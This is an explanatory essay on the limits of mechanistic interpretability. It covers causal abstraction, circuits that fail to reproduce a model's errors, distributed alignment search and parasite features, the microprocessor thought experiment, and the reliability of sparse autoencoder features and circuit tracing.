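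A trained network is somewhere in between. Engineers choose its training data and its loss, but these don't fully determine what it computes on new inputs. The intended function may also differ from the one that training rewards. Language models are first trained to predict the next token of a text, so this training favours "Mary" over "John" only as far as the texts do.

Simplicity is a third candidate. Addition is simpler than quaddition, so perhaps a system that fits both is an adder. Kripke replied that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. David Lewis relied instead on how natural a property is, independently of human judgement. For Lewis, quaddition is less natural than addition because it requires doing something different once the numbers get large, and nothing in the person corresponds to that change.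 Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers mathematical functions as well as physical properties.

Another objection to simplicity is that people know what they mean by "plus" without comparing hypotheses. This matters for a theory of meaning, but much less for machines, because an engineer who finds an unfamiliar device has to infer what it computes. Lewis's point is also easier to apply to machines, because a quadder must differ physically from an adder in some way that makes it switch at 57, and an engineer can look for that difference.

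### A less simple model that fits exactly

Geiger, Harding and Icard raise the same problem for causal abstraction. They require that a part of a system that represents something can also misrepresent it. Suppose a network that compares two pairs of objects has a state that normally means "the second pair matches". It also enters this state when the second pair is a 3 and an 8, and then gives the wrong answer. It is natural to say that the state misrepresents the 3 and the 8 as the same, and that this explains the wrong answer.

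This explanation assumes that the right high-level model is $M$, whose variable for the second pair means "same". But $M$ is only an approximate abstraction of the network, since its prediction for the 3 and the 8 is false. Another model, $M^*$, has a variable that means "same, or a 3 and an 8", and it fits the network exactly. According to $M^*$, the state is correct and the network has not misrepresented anything. Calling the deviation an error therefore requires a reason to prefer $M$, the less accurate model.

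Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest a few possible reasons. If a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error, it may tend to correct the network, so that $M$ is an ideal towards which the network moves. They cite Cameron Buckner's *A forward-looking theory of content* (2022) for this idea. $M$ may also be simpler, and habitually choosing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions.

Correction is easy to find during some training runs. In the transformers that Sheppard and colleagues trained on division modulo 97, accuracy on held-out problems caught up only long after the network had learned the training problems. Nobody corrected the network's answers to the held-out problems, but training still moved it towards the right operation. An $M^*$ that exactly fitted the network's errors at one point in training would soon have been out of date, whereas $M$ described the operation it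 was coming to perform. Once training stops and the weights are fixed, however, this tendency is only a fact about the network's past.

Labelling an answer as wrong doesn't guarantee correction either. The altered comparison network from earlier, with a weight of −1.01 instead of −0.99, wrongly outputs yes when only the second pair differs. On these inputs, the sum inside the final ReLU is negative, so a tiny change in any weight leaves the output at 0. These mistakes would therefore contribute nothing to the gradient, even if the network were trained on the right labels.

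Simplicity is also no reason to prefer $M$ in this network. The rule "yes, unless the first pair differs and the second matches" describes the network exactly and takes a single ordinary logic gate, as the intended rule does. In the case of the 3 and the 8, however, $M$ is simpler, because $M^*$ needs an exception.

Prediction seems the most useful of the three reasons, because it distinguishes a better theory from a list of known exceptions. If $M^*$ only records mistakes that researchers have already seen, it makes the same predictions as $M$ for all other inputs. But if the deviations follow a pattern that also holds for new inputs, a model that includes the pattern will predict better. Geiger, Harding and Icard report some evidence that finding an algorithm's variables in a network helps to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs. In 2025 work by Huang and colleagues, finding such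 variables helped to predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as checking whether a price lies between two numbers when the price is in a different currency.

### Circuits that correct the model's mistakes

A circuit is also a description of what a network does, and it can also leave out the network's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often circuits give the same answer as the full model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. The paper sorts the prompts using each task's rule for the right answer, but scores the circuit against the model's own answer, so on a prompt the model gets wrong, the circuit has to give the same wrong answer.

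Their main case was GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John, Mary and the drink. The model had to choose between the two names, and chose wrongly on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. The circuits were the published manual one, which consists of 26 attention heads at particular positions, and those produced by three automated methods, ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. The table gives results with everything outside the circuit replaced by average activations, except that the manual circuit keeps all the MLPs. Faithfulness here compares average margins, on a scale where 0 is an empty circuit and 1 is the full model.

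| Circuit | Faithfulness | Correct choices reproduced | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Since there are only two names to choose from, a circuit that fails to reproduce an error gives the right answer. The manual circuit therefore gets about 99.4% of prompts right, slightly more than the model it is meant to explain, which gets 99.1% right. The circuit agrees with the model on 98.8% of prompts, so an overall agreement score would hide how often it fails to reproduce the model's errors. A "circuit" that always gave the right name would agree with the model even more often, on 99.1% of prompts, without reproducing any of its errors.

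All three automated methods tried to match the model's full distribution of outputs, including on prompts where it was wrong, so an objective that rewarded right answers can't explain any failure to reproduce the model's errors. EAP-IG did best on errors, but its circuit has 6,498 edges, compared with 402 for ACDC.

The type of ablation also matters. When Zhang and colleagues replaced activations with those from a similar prompt instead of an average, the manual circuit reproduced 40.6% of errors, but its agreement on correct choices fell to 91.2% and its faithfulness to 0.644. (Circuit scores have other problems too, apart from their treatment of errors.)

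### Close calls

The errors may simply have been lost because a model often has a small margin when it is wrong, so almost any disturbance could change its answer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues were able to pair 805 of the 884 errors with correct choices whose margins were within 0.1 logits of theirs.

For the manual circuit with average activations, agreement was 94.9% on these correct choices and 14.8% on the matching errors. A disturbance with no preferred direction would have changed both kinds of answer about equally often. The circuit changed most of the wrong answers and few of the right ones, so whatever it leaves out must tend to push the answers to these sentences towards the wrong name. The gap shrank more for EAP-IG, where agreement was 81.9% on the correct choices and 42.4% on the errors. Some gap remained for all four circuits under each of the three types of ablation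 the researchers tried.

Results on other tasks were mixed. In one task, a small transformer predicted the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function, choosing from 14 candidates, and was wrong on about 35% of prompts. When the researchers used average activations, the manual circuit reproduced 77.1% of the transformer's correct choices and 35.8% of its errors. With activations from another prompt, the two rates were nearly equal, mainly because the rate for correct choices fell to 47.2%. The EAP-IG circuit with average activations reproduced a larger share of the errors (69.4%) than of the correct choices (65.6%).

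Zhang and colleagues also tested larger models on multiple-choice science questions and subtraction. Gemma-2 2B got 38.4% of the harder science questions wrong in the data used to find its circuit, so its errors were not rare. Even so, a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

For Llama-3.1 8B on the same questions, matching correct answers to errors by margin removed the gap. A circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of the errors, but only 46.7% of the correct answers with margins like the errors'. Here the circuit seems to be a poor guide to the model's close decisions, whether right or wrong. For Gemma on the easier science questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained after matching, at circuit sizes from 5% to 20% of the edges. The subtraction result supports few conclusions, because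 the researchers could match only 20 of 56 errors.

Giving errors more weight in the search for a circuit helped to reproduce them. On the name task, raising their share of the objective to 50% increased ACDC's error agreement from 9.3% to 37.0%, though agreement on correct choices fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Replacing activations with ones taken from other errors also seemed to help, but it reproduced no more errors than adding a constant to the logit of the repeated name, which makes wrong answers more common without explaining any of them.

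### Restoring what the circuit left out

Zhang and colleagues then searched for the parts that the manual circuit was missing. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at one kind of position, and selected 63. They tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The manual circuit reproduced 14.2% of these errors, and the extended circuit reproduced 75.1%. Agreement on correct choices fell from 99.34% to 98.93%.

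The extension reproduced 137 more errors and lost 106 correct choices. Random extensions with a similar structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of errors. A constant bias towards the repeated name reproduced 20%, with the same agreement on correct choices. The selected heads therefore carry information about which prompts the model will get wrong. The loss of correct choices may be larger than it first appeared, since in a further check on 5,200 prompts it was 0.85 points, above the 0.5 limit the researchers had set.

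For example, the model completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney" instead of "Sara". In the manual circuit, inhibition heads detect the repeated name and steer the name movers away from it. The added heads bring in information about the object (the bone), which changes what the inhibition heads pass on. When the researchers gave the manual circuit only this changed signal, the circuit made the same mistake as the model on 120 of the 137 prompts. A separate route through five heads in the first layer alters how later heads retrieve the correct name, and this route alone reproduced 35 of the errors.

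These errors are a reason to prefer an $M^*$ that includes the object's influence, because that influence carries over to new prompts. But that model is more than three times as large as the original circuit and still doesn't reproduce 56 of the 225 errors. The 26 heads may be the better explanation of how GPT-2 small usually picks the right name, though they don't explain why it picked Courtney.

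There are also reasons to keep $M$ and treat the object as interference, much as Chomsky treats limited memory. The inhibition heads and name movers do their usual jobs on most of these prompts, but with a misleading signal. The researchers could also remove part of the interference by giving the added heads the information those heads would have received if the object had been a snack. The extended circuit then chose the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When the researchers held the inhibition heads' outputs fixed during this change, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so much of the object's effect passes through these heads. They don't know what about a bone misleads the model, so they can't yet say which other objects would do the same.

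## Top-down analysis: looking for a hypothesised algorithm

Top-down analysis tests only the variables that someone has thought of, so it can easily miss an influence like the bone's. The analysis ends with a score for how well the network fits the hypothesised algorithm, and both middling and perfect scores can mislead.

### From algorithm to score

Suppose a researcher hypothesises that a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying. The researcher chooses the carry as the variable to look for and works out how changing it should change the answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source. Only the base carries a 1, so replacing its carry with the source's should change the algorithm's answer from 42 to 32. If some part of the network's state holds the carry, an interchange intervention on that part should also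 change the network's answer from 42 to 32.

The researcher still has to find that part, which may be spread over many units. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, therefore looks for directions instead of units. If $r$ is a direction of length 1, and $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the states on the base and the source, the intervention produces the state

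$$h' = h_b + (r \cdot h_s - r \cdot h_b)\,r.$$

For example, take $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, $h_b = (2, 1)$ and $h_s = (5, 0)$. The base has component 2 along $r$ and the source has component 3, so the new state is $(2, 1) + (3 - 2)(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 1.8)$. It has the source's component along $r$ and keeps the base's component perpendicular to $r$.

DAS starts with random directions. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm supplies the answer that the network should give after the intervention, and gradient descent adjusts the directions, but not the network's weights, to make that answer more probable. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs. Originally, researchers had to choose the number of directions by hand, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural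 networks* (2025) sets out a general form in which an invertible alignment map divides the state into a group of coordinates for each variable and a leftover group for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

DAS searches for the directions that best fit the hypothesis, so a low score after a thorough search is fairly good evidence against it. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare such methods on shared tasks and models. DAS generally did best at finding variables. Features from sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a larger set of features with only a few active at a time, did no better than ordinary units. The table gives some of DAS's IIA scores. The first two rows come from multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, where the hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right choice and then looks up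 its letter.

| Variable | Model | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right choice | Llama-3.1 8B | 77% | 91% |
| Letter of the right choice | Llama-3.1 8B | 94% | 100% |
| Carry | Llama-3.1 8B | 54% | 65% |
| Carry | Gemma-2 2B | 31% | 35% |

Half of the test pairs for the carry always require the intervention to change the model's answer, and about half of the rest do too, so an intervention that did nothing would be right about a quarter of the time. Mueller and colleagues describe Gemma's results as no better than chance and Llama's as only a faint sign of success. They suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way that linear directions can't capture.

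The benchmark also compares methods for finding circuits. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of a network's edges to all of them, so that the choice of size doesn't decide the ranking. It gives two overall scores, one for how well the circuits perform the task and one for how closely they match the full model. Fast approximations sometimes did much better than ablating every edge in turn, possibly because the effects of single edges don't predict the effect of removing many together.

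### Layers that fit no single hypothesis

If 65% of interventions succeed, the hypothesised algorithm could be mostly right, right for some inputs, or wrong in a way that happens to give many of the same answers. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) studies this problem on a task with few plausible algorithms. The researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three whole numbers from 1 to 10, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, until it got all 1,000 sums right. At a given layer, the model might still hold the numbers separately, have added two of them, or have added all three. Each possibility gives a hypothesis with one intermediate variable, such as $X + Y$, and the researchers looked for each variable in all 12 layers.

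DAS could find each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between these layers, the scores changed gradually, and no hypothesis about a single number or a partial sum fitted fully. $X + Y$ fitted better than the other partial sums, probably because the model can use $X$ but not $Z$ when it processes $Y$.

Pîslar and colleagues infer that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs, so they combine hypotheses by applying each to a different set of inputs. For example, a combined model might add $X$ and $Y$ first if $X$ is at most 3, add $Y$ and $Z$ first if $X$ is between 4 and 6, and add all three at once if $X$ is larger. Inputs that fit none of the informative hypotheses go to a trivial one, which says only that the model outputs the total.

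This creates a trade-off between faithfulness, which they measure by IIA, and strength, the share of inputs that the informative hypotheses cover. Assigning every input to the trivial hypothesis gives perfect faithfulness and zero strength. Suppose that $X + Y$ fits perfectly on 400 of the 1,000 inputs and $Z$ fits perfectly on another 300. Combining the two gives a strength of 0.7 with perfect faithfulness. To reach that strength alone, $X + Y$ would have to cover 300 more inputs, which it may fit badly.

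In layer 7 of the adding network, combined models were stronger than single ones when the required faithfulness was 0.9 or more. At 0.8, the advantage disappeared. GPT-2 small was also trained to evaluate 64 logical expressions, such as "not (not $X$ and $Y$)". In layer 10, one combination covered 88% of the expressions with perfect faithfulness, while the single hypotheses covered less than half.

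These gains come partly from the method itself. A greedy search assigns inputs to hypotheses after seeing which interventions succeed, and the score counts only pairs of inputs within the same group. A search with that much freedom will find some coverage even if the groups are meaningless. The groups are explanations only if they have a description that also predicts which group a new input belongs to.

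### Sorting inputs by what they can exchange

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, add such a test. Their simplest example is a version of GPT-2 small that they trained to evaluate

$$o_5 = (o_1 \text{ and } o_2) \text{ or } o_3,$$

where each of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ records whether two particular tokens in the input are the same or different. Each is true half the time, and the model gets 99.7% of cases right. The researchers started with a deliberately crude hypothesis whose only variable was the answer, $o_5$. In layer 7, at a position before the end of the input, DAS found a direction for it with an IIA of about 0.78.

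A feature that tracks only $o_3$ would get almost the same score. Swapping it gives the base the source's $o_3$ but keeps the base's $o_4$ (Li and colleagues' name for "$o_1$ and $o_2$"). The result differs from the source's answer only if the source's $o_3$ is false and the two inputs have different values of $o_4$. Since $o_4$ is true for a quarter of the inputs, this happens in 0.5 × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 19% of pairs, giving an IIA of 0.81.

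The method finds this pattern without assuming it. The researchers first discard inputs that the model gets wrong, so that failures count against the hypothesis and not the model's ability. They then test every pair of remaining inputs in both directions and connect the two inputs if both interventions succeed. In the resulting graph, they look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. Here, $o_4$ was always false in that group and always true among the remaining inputs. When $o_4$ is false, $o_5$ equals $o_3$, so a feature for $o_3$ behaves like a feature for the answer. When $o_4$ is true, the answer is true whatever $o_3$ is, so swapping $o_3$ doesn't change the answer. Most of the failures occur between inputs from different groups, which differ in $o_4$, the variable that the hypothesis left out.

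Li and colleagues then added $o_4$ to the hypothesis and applied the procedure to $o_4$, splitting it into $o_1$ and $o_2$. The result also distinguished the intended formula from "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)", which always gives the same answers through different intermediate steps. To check that the groups weren't an accident of the sample, they trained classifiers to predict a new input's group, either from the values of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ or from the model's internal features. Both kinds of classifier worked well.

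The right formula for this task was known in advance, so the result mainly shows that the method can work. A harder case used Gemma-2 2B and lists of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs of inputs were interchangeable in both directions. The well-explained group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements or the last one, while the rest were mostly about statements in the middle. New inputs selected by a classifier that used only the position had an IIA of 90%, and those selected by one that used internal features had an IIA of 98%. The hypothesis therefore describes the model well at the ends of the list but poorly in the middle.

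High scores within a group can also provide almost no evidence for a hypothesis. In another experiment, the researchers looked for a variable in Llama-3.1 8B that records the language people speak in a city. The overall IIA on new examples was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. If both cities are English-speaking, the hypothesis predicts that the answer stays the same, so a swap that did nothing would also succeed. Li and colleagues therefore take the groups as a sign that the learned directions separate a few major languages without representing language in general. The evidence from the lists is better, because questions about the first and last statements have different answers.

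### Any algorithm in any network

A perfect score can also be misleading. In GPT-2 small's three-number sums, the variable for the total had a perfect IIA in every layer, including layers where the model still held $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ separately. The directions that DAS found in those layers must have carried enough information about the three numbers for later layers to add them, rather than a finished sum, so swapping those directions also swapped the total.

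*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, the first paper on DAS, reports a similar case. It found a perfect alignment for a variable that records whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal", but the representation split into parts that identify the individual words. The paper also found a perfect alignment for whether two objects are equal. That representation did not split in this way, which is better evidence that the network had computed the relation itself.

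Both examples use rotations, which are a restricted kind of alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without restrictions on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, with a perfect score on every interchange intervention. Their proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
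- In every layer, different inputs produce different states.
- In every layer, at least one state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If each state corresponds to only one input, an unrestricted map can treat every state separately, like an entry in a lookup table. It can then arrange the entries so that each swap leads to a state with the answer the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. The map must already contain information about what the network does with every state, which the researchers describe as an extreme form of overfitting.

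A theorem about what maps exist doesn't show that anyone could learn one from data, so they also ran experiments. In the first, small three-layer networks compared two pairs of objects, each a list of four numbers, as in the task of Geiger, Harding and Icard. With rotations, the IIA for the two intermediate comparisons fell substantially in the third layer. A flexible non-linear map had nearly perfect scores in all three layers, so the drop doesn't show that the network had already combined the comparisons by then. The flexible map also had an IIA above 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

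The second experiment used sentences like the one about John, Mary and the drink. The algorithm's intermediate variable recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A non-linear map gave an IIA of 100% on the untrained, randomly initialised models. It could also match the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. This goes beyond the theorem, because those models violate its last assumption. The success must come largely from the map, which has learned to do the task itself.

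The non-linear map's IIA was low when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. In the task with pairs of objects, the map also failed to match an algorithm that first copies the whole first object, with an IIA of around 50%. The researchers think their map was too small to match this algorithm. Testing a map on new names is therefore useful, but a low IIA doesn't rule out a non-linear variable that a better-trained map could find.

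Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is reason to think that a network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, a researcher has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no principled way to do this. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, IIA with a linear map rose during training along with the model's accuracy, which makes the linear map look more trustworthy. But IIA with a linear map was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so linear maps may also have partly learned the task.

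### A carry worth three

An earlier dispute had raised doubts about linear maps. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that swapping a direction can change the output through a "dormant parallel pathway", which the network doesn't normally use. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on some property of the input, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read only the second, which is 0 for every ordinary input. Swapping along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, with (−1, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now active and can change the output, which makes it look as though the network normally uses the property.

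Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how the experiments trained and evaluated the directions. Part of their reply, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Parasite Features*, is that a real representation may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. For example, an early layer could write the property along the diagonal, so that the ordinary states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A swap along the diagonal then also changes the first coordinate, which later layers ignore, but this does no harm because the second coordinate does carry the property.

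This reply seems right. The first case is an illusion because the second coordinate doesn't vary with the property on ordinary inputs, which an experimenter can check. Makelov and colleagues don't reject such interventions altogether either, and discuss what further evidence would support them.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe a more general problem, in which the model may normally use both directions, but for unrelated purposes. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other steers the output. A linear map can join them into what the paper calls a parasite feature. For instance, language models can tell "man" from "woman" and choose between "is" and "are", but a subject's gender doesn't affect whether the verb is singular or plural. Yet the researchers found a linear map for Pythia-1B under which swapping the subject's gender pushed the model from singular towards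 plural verbs.

A rotation has to read and write along the same direction. A more general linear map can read along $r$ and write along a different vector $w$, as long as $r \cdot w = 1$:

$$h' = h_b + (r \cdot h_s - r \cdot h_b)\,w.$$

Take $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 5)$, with a first coordinate of 1 for men and −1 for women. Suppose the second coordinate is near 0 for both, and the verb becomes plural if that coordinate falls below −4. Moving from a man to a woman adds −2 × (1, 5) = (−2, −10), which makes the verb plural. Swapping one man for another changes nothing, so the map passes every such test. The paper proves that this always works if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the variation within each group. A second theorem covers rotations, under stricter conditions.

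The same thing happened with the carry. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used maps that rotate the state and then apply a general linear map to just two coordinates, which makes them only slightly more flexible than rotations. With these maps, they could intervene on layer 20 of Llama-3.1 8B and change the answer as the carrying algorithm predicts. For example, with 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, a successful intervention changes the answer from 91 to 81. This seems to supply the variable that couldn't be found with rotations in the benchmark.

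The researchers then removed the two-dimensional subspace they had found with the map. The model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points, so the subspace may matter very slightly more than a random one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still use the subspace despite the small drop, since language models can compensate for missing components.

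The researchers found further evidence by moving the model's state to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recording how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were clearly separated along one direction, while the answer rose or fell by 10 along the perpendicular direction. All the ordinary states lay in the region between, where the answer didn't change. By contrast, the model does use the subject's number to choose between "is" and "are". When the researchers looked for that feature, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce the corresponding verbs.

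In the most convincing check, the researchers used the same layer and training method to look for a "carry" that would change the answer by each number from 1 to 9, instead of by 10. They found one every time, with at least 96.6% accuracy. In column addition a carry is worth ten, so a carry worth three isn't part of the hypothesised algorithm. Since the method finds one anyway, its success with 10 is hardly evidence that Llama carries.

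This kind of control is useful because it is hard to say in general when a feature is a parasite. The definition requires the two directions to be causally independent when the model runs normally, but Sutter and colleagues explain this requirement only informally. The independence is obvious for gender and verb number, but much less so for a carry and a change of ten in the answer. Going back to rotations may not rule out parasites either. In GPT-2 medium, rotations linked gender to verb number about as well as the more flexible maps did, which might mean that the rotations relied on parasites too.

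This doesn't rule out a carry variable in Llama, since the model could represent one non-linearly. Detecting it would take a more flexible map, which would also be more likely to find a carry variable that isn't there. To be evidence of a real one, the map would have to succeed with a carry worth ten and fail with a carry worth three.

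## Bottom-up analysis: building an account from the parts

Bottom-up analysis can begin without a hypothesis about a carry or any other variable. The analyst chooses a set of units, divides the system's activity among them, describes what each unit does, recombines them and compares the result with the original. Each step introduces some approximation. A 2017 study tried this kind of analysis on a system that engineers already understood completely.

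### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers describe this chip as a hierarchy. At the top level, it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then uses an arithmetic unit to combine numbers stored in registers. The arithmetic unit contains an adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

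An earlier project had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it and record the state of every transistor at every moment. They treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours, though they simulated only the start-up of each.

They first removed one transistor at a time and checked which games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add, which one game needed and another didn't. None is specialised for a game, though a neuroscientist might call some of them Donkey Kong transistors. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier thought experiment, makes a similar point about computers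 hit with a hammer. If the picture disappears when the video card is damaged, that shows the card is necessary but not how the computer works.

Other methods also found patterns that were real but unhelpful. The activity of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they had no direct role in setting it. Regions of the chip had rhythms that looked like brain waves but were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, some of which tracked the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Those signals matter, but finding them doesn't reveal the cycle of fetching, decoding and calculating.

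More data wouldn't have helped, since the simulation already gave a complete and noiseless record. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* suggests that examining and disturbing the parts of a brain isn't enough partly because nobody knows in advance which level of organisation matters for a given behaviour. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) builds on the microprocessor study and defines reverse engineering as faithful summarising, where the description has to match the computation and be concise. The chip's wiring diagram matches the computation perfectly but isn't concise.

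Jonas and Kording acknowledge that starting a game involves many functions at once, and that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, objects that they never tried stimulating the parts. Someone who could set the voltages on a single transistor would soon learn what it does. They could then do the same with a few transistors that form a gate, then with an adder, gradually working up to the engineers' description of the chip.

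This objection seems right for the chip, because the chip has modules to find. Benster doubts that we know what a brain's modules are, or whether it has any. Neural networks fall in between, because researchers can set any activation, as they could with the chip, but first have to decide which activations belong together.

### Choosing the units

Neurons are the obvious units of a network, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated properties because features share directions. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, which learns to copy a layer's activations using a large set of features called a dictionary. If $h$ is the layer's state, $\hat{h}$ is the copy and $z_1, z_2, \dots$ are the strengths of the features, the simplest version minimises

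$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda(z_1 + z_2 + \dots).$$

The first term rewards accurate copying, and the second keeps most features inactive.

The penalty makes the copy slightly wrong even if the dictionary contains exactly the right features. Suppose the state consists of a single feature with a strength of 1. The loss is then $(1-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the copy is 10% too small. Newer designs largely remove this bias by estimating a feature's strength separately from whether it is active.

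More seriously, the penalty can change what the features mean. Suppose a network represents both whether a word starts with S and whether it is the word "short". A natural dictionary has a feature for each, and both are active on "short". Another dictionary has one feature for everything about "short", including its first letter, and a second feature for all other words that start with S. Both dictionaries reproduce the state perfectly, but the second incurs a smaller penalty because it needs only one active feature for "short".

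Shi and colleagues report a feature in Gemma-2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with S but did not activate on "short". Removing a separate feature for "short" on that word lowered the right letter's logit by more than 6 relative to the average wrong letter, while removing any other feature changed this gap by less than 0.5. The label "starts with S" would therefore have described the first feature correctly for most words, but not for "short".

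The analyst also chooses the number of features, and the loss is a poor guide to that choice. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial test in which the data contained only two features, but a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. Another test used 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Two designs accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data but recovered only three of the directions, while a different design recovered 99.9% of them. Accurate copying is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the units the network uses.

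### Describing what each unit does

Researchers usually describe a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. This can produce convincing descriptions of directions in activation space that have no particular meaning. Shi and colleagues review a 2021 experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists of sentences that most activated a single coordinate. They found one in 82% of the lists for random directions, but in only 14% of lists of random sentences. Nearby points in BERT's activation space tend to represent similar sentences, so almost any direction picks out a coherent group.

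Automatic scoring has a similar weakness. One common score measures how well a language model predicts when a feature is active from the feature's description. Trained dictionaries scored 0.90, but dictionaries whose output directions or input weights stayed at random values scored 0.87.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give examples of how descriptions of features can be wrong. Based on the texts that activated one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they thought it represented sums ending in 5, but it actually represented the addition-table entry for 6 and 9. They could find such mistakes because addition is regular enough to check every feature on all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99, whereas nobody can check a feature for refusing requests that way.

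They also wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during", and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model uses the word. To deal with this, the researchers often group related features by hand under one name. The label "say 'during'" then idealises the group, since no member does exactly what the label describes.

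### Putting the parts back together

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how features affect one another. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and help reconstruct the outputs of the MLPs in that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. A version for a smaller 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active at each token, and an error of about 11.5%.

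These figures describe how well the features reconstruct each MLP's output when given the real model's activations. If the transcoder replaces all the MLPs at once, features in later layers receive inputs that contain errors from earlier layers, and the errors can accumulate. With every MLP replaced, the 18-layer model's most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts that the model got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

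To explain the model's output on a particular prompt, they therefore calculate the difference between each MLP's real output and its reconstruction, and add it back as a constant called an error node. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, however poor the features are.

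Suppose an MLP's output is 10 and the features account for 8 of it, so the error node supplies the other 2. An experimenter then weakens an earlier feature. The real MLP's output falls to 6, but the local replacement model gives 7, because its features now contribute 5 and the error node still supplies 2. The exact match on the original prompt is no evidence for the traced account, because the researchers built it in by using the error node to make up the difference. The account's predictions about interventions can be wrong, so checking them does test it.

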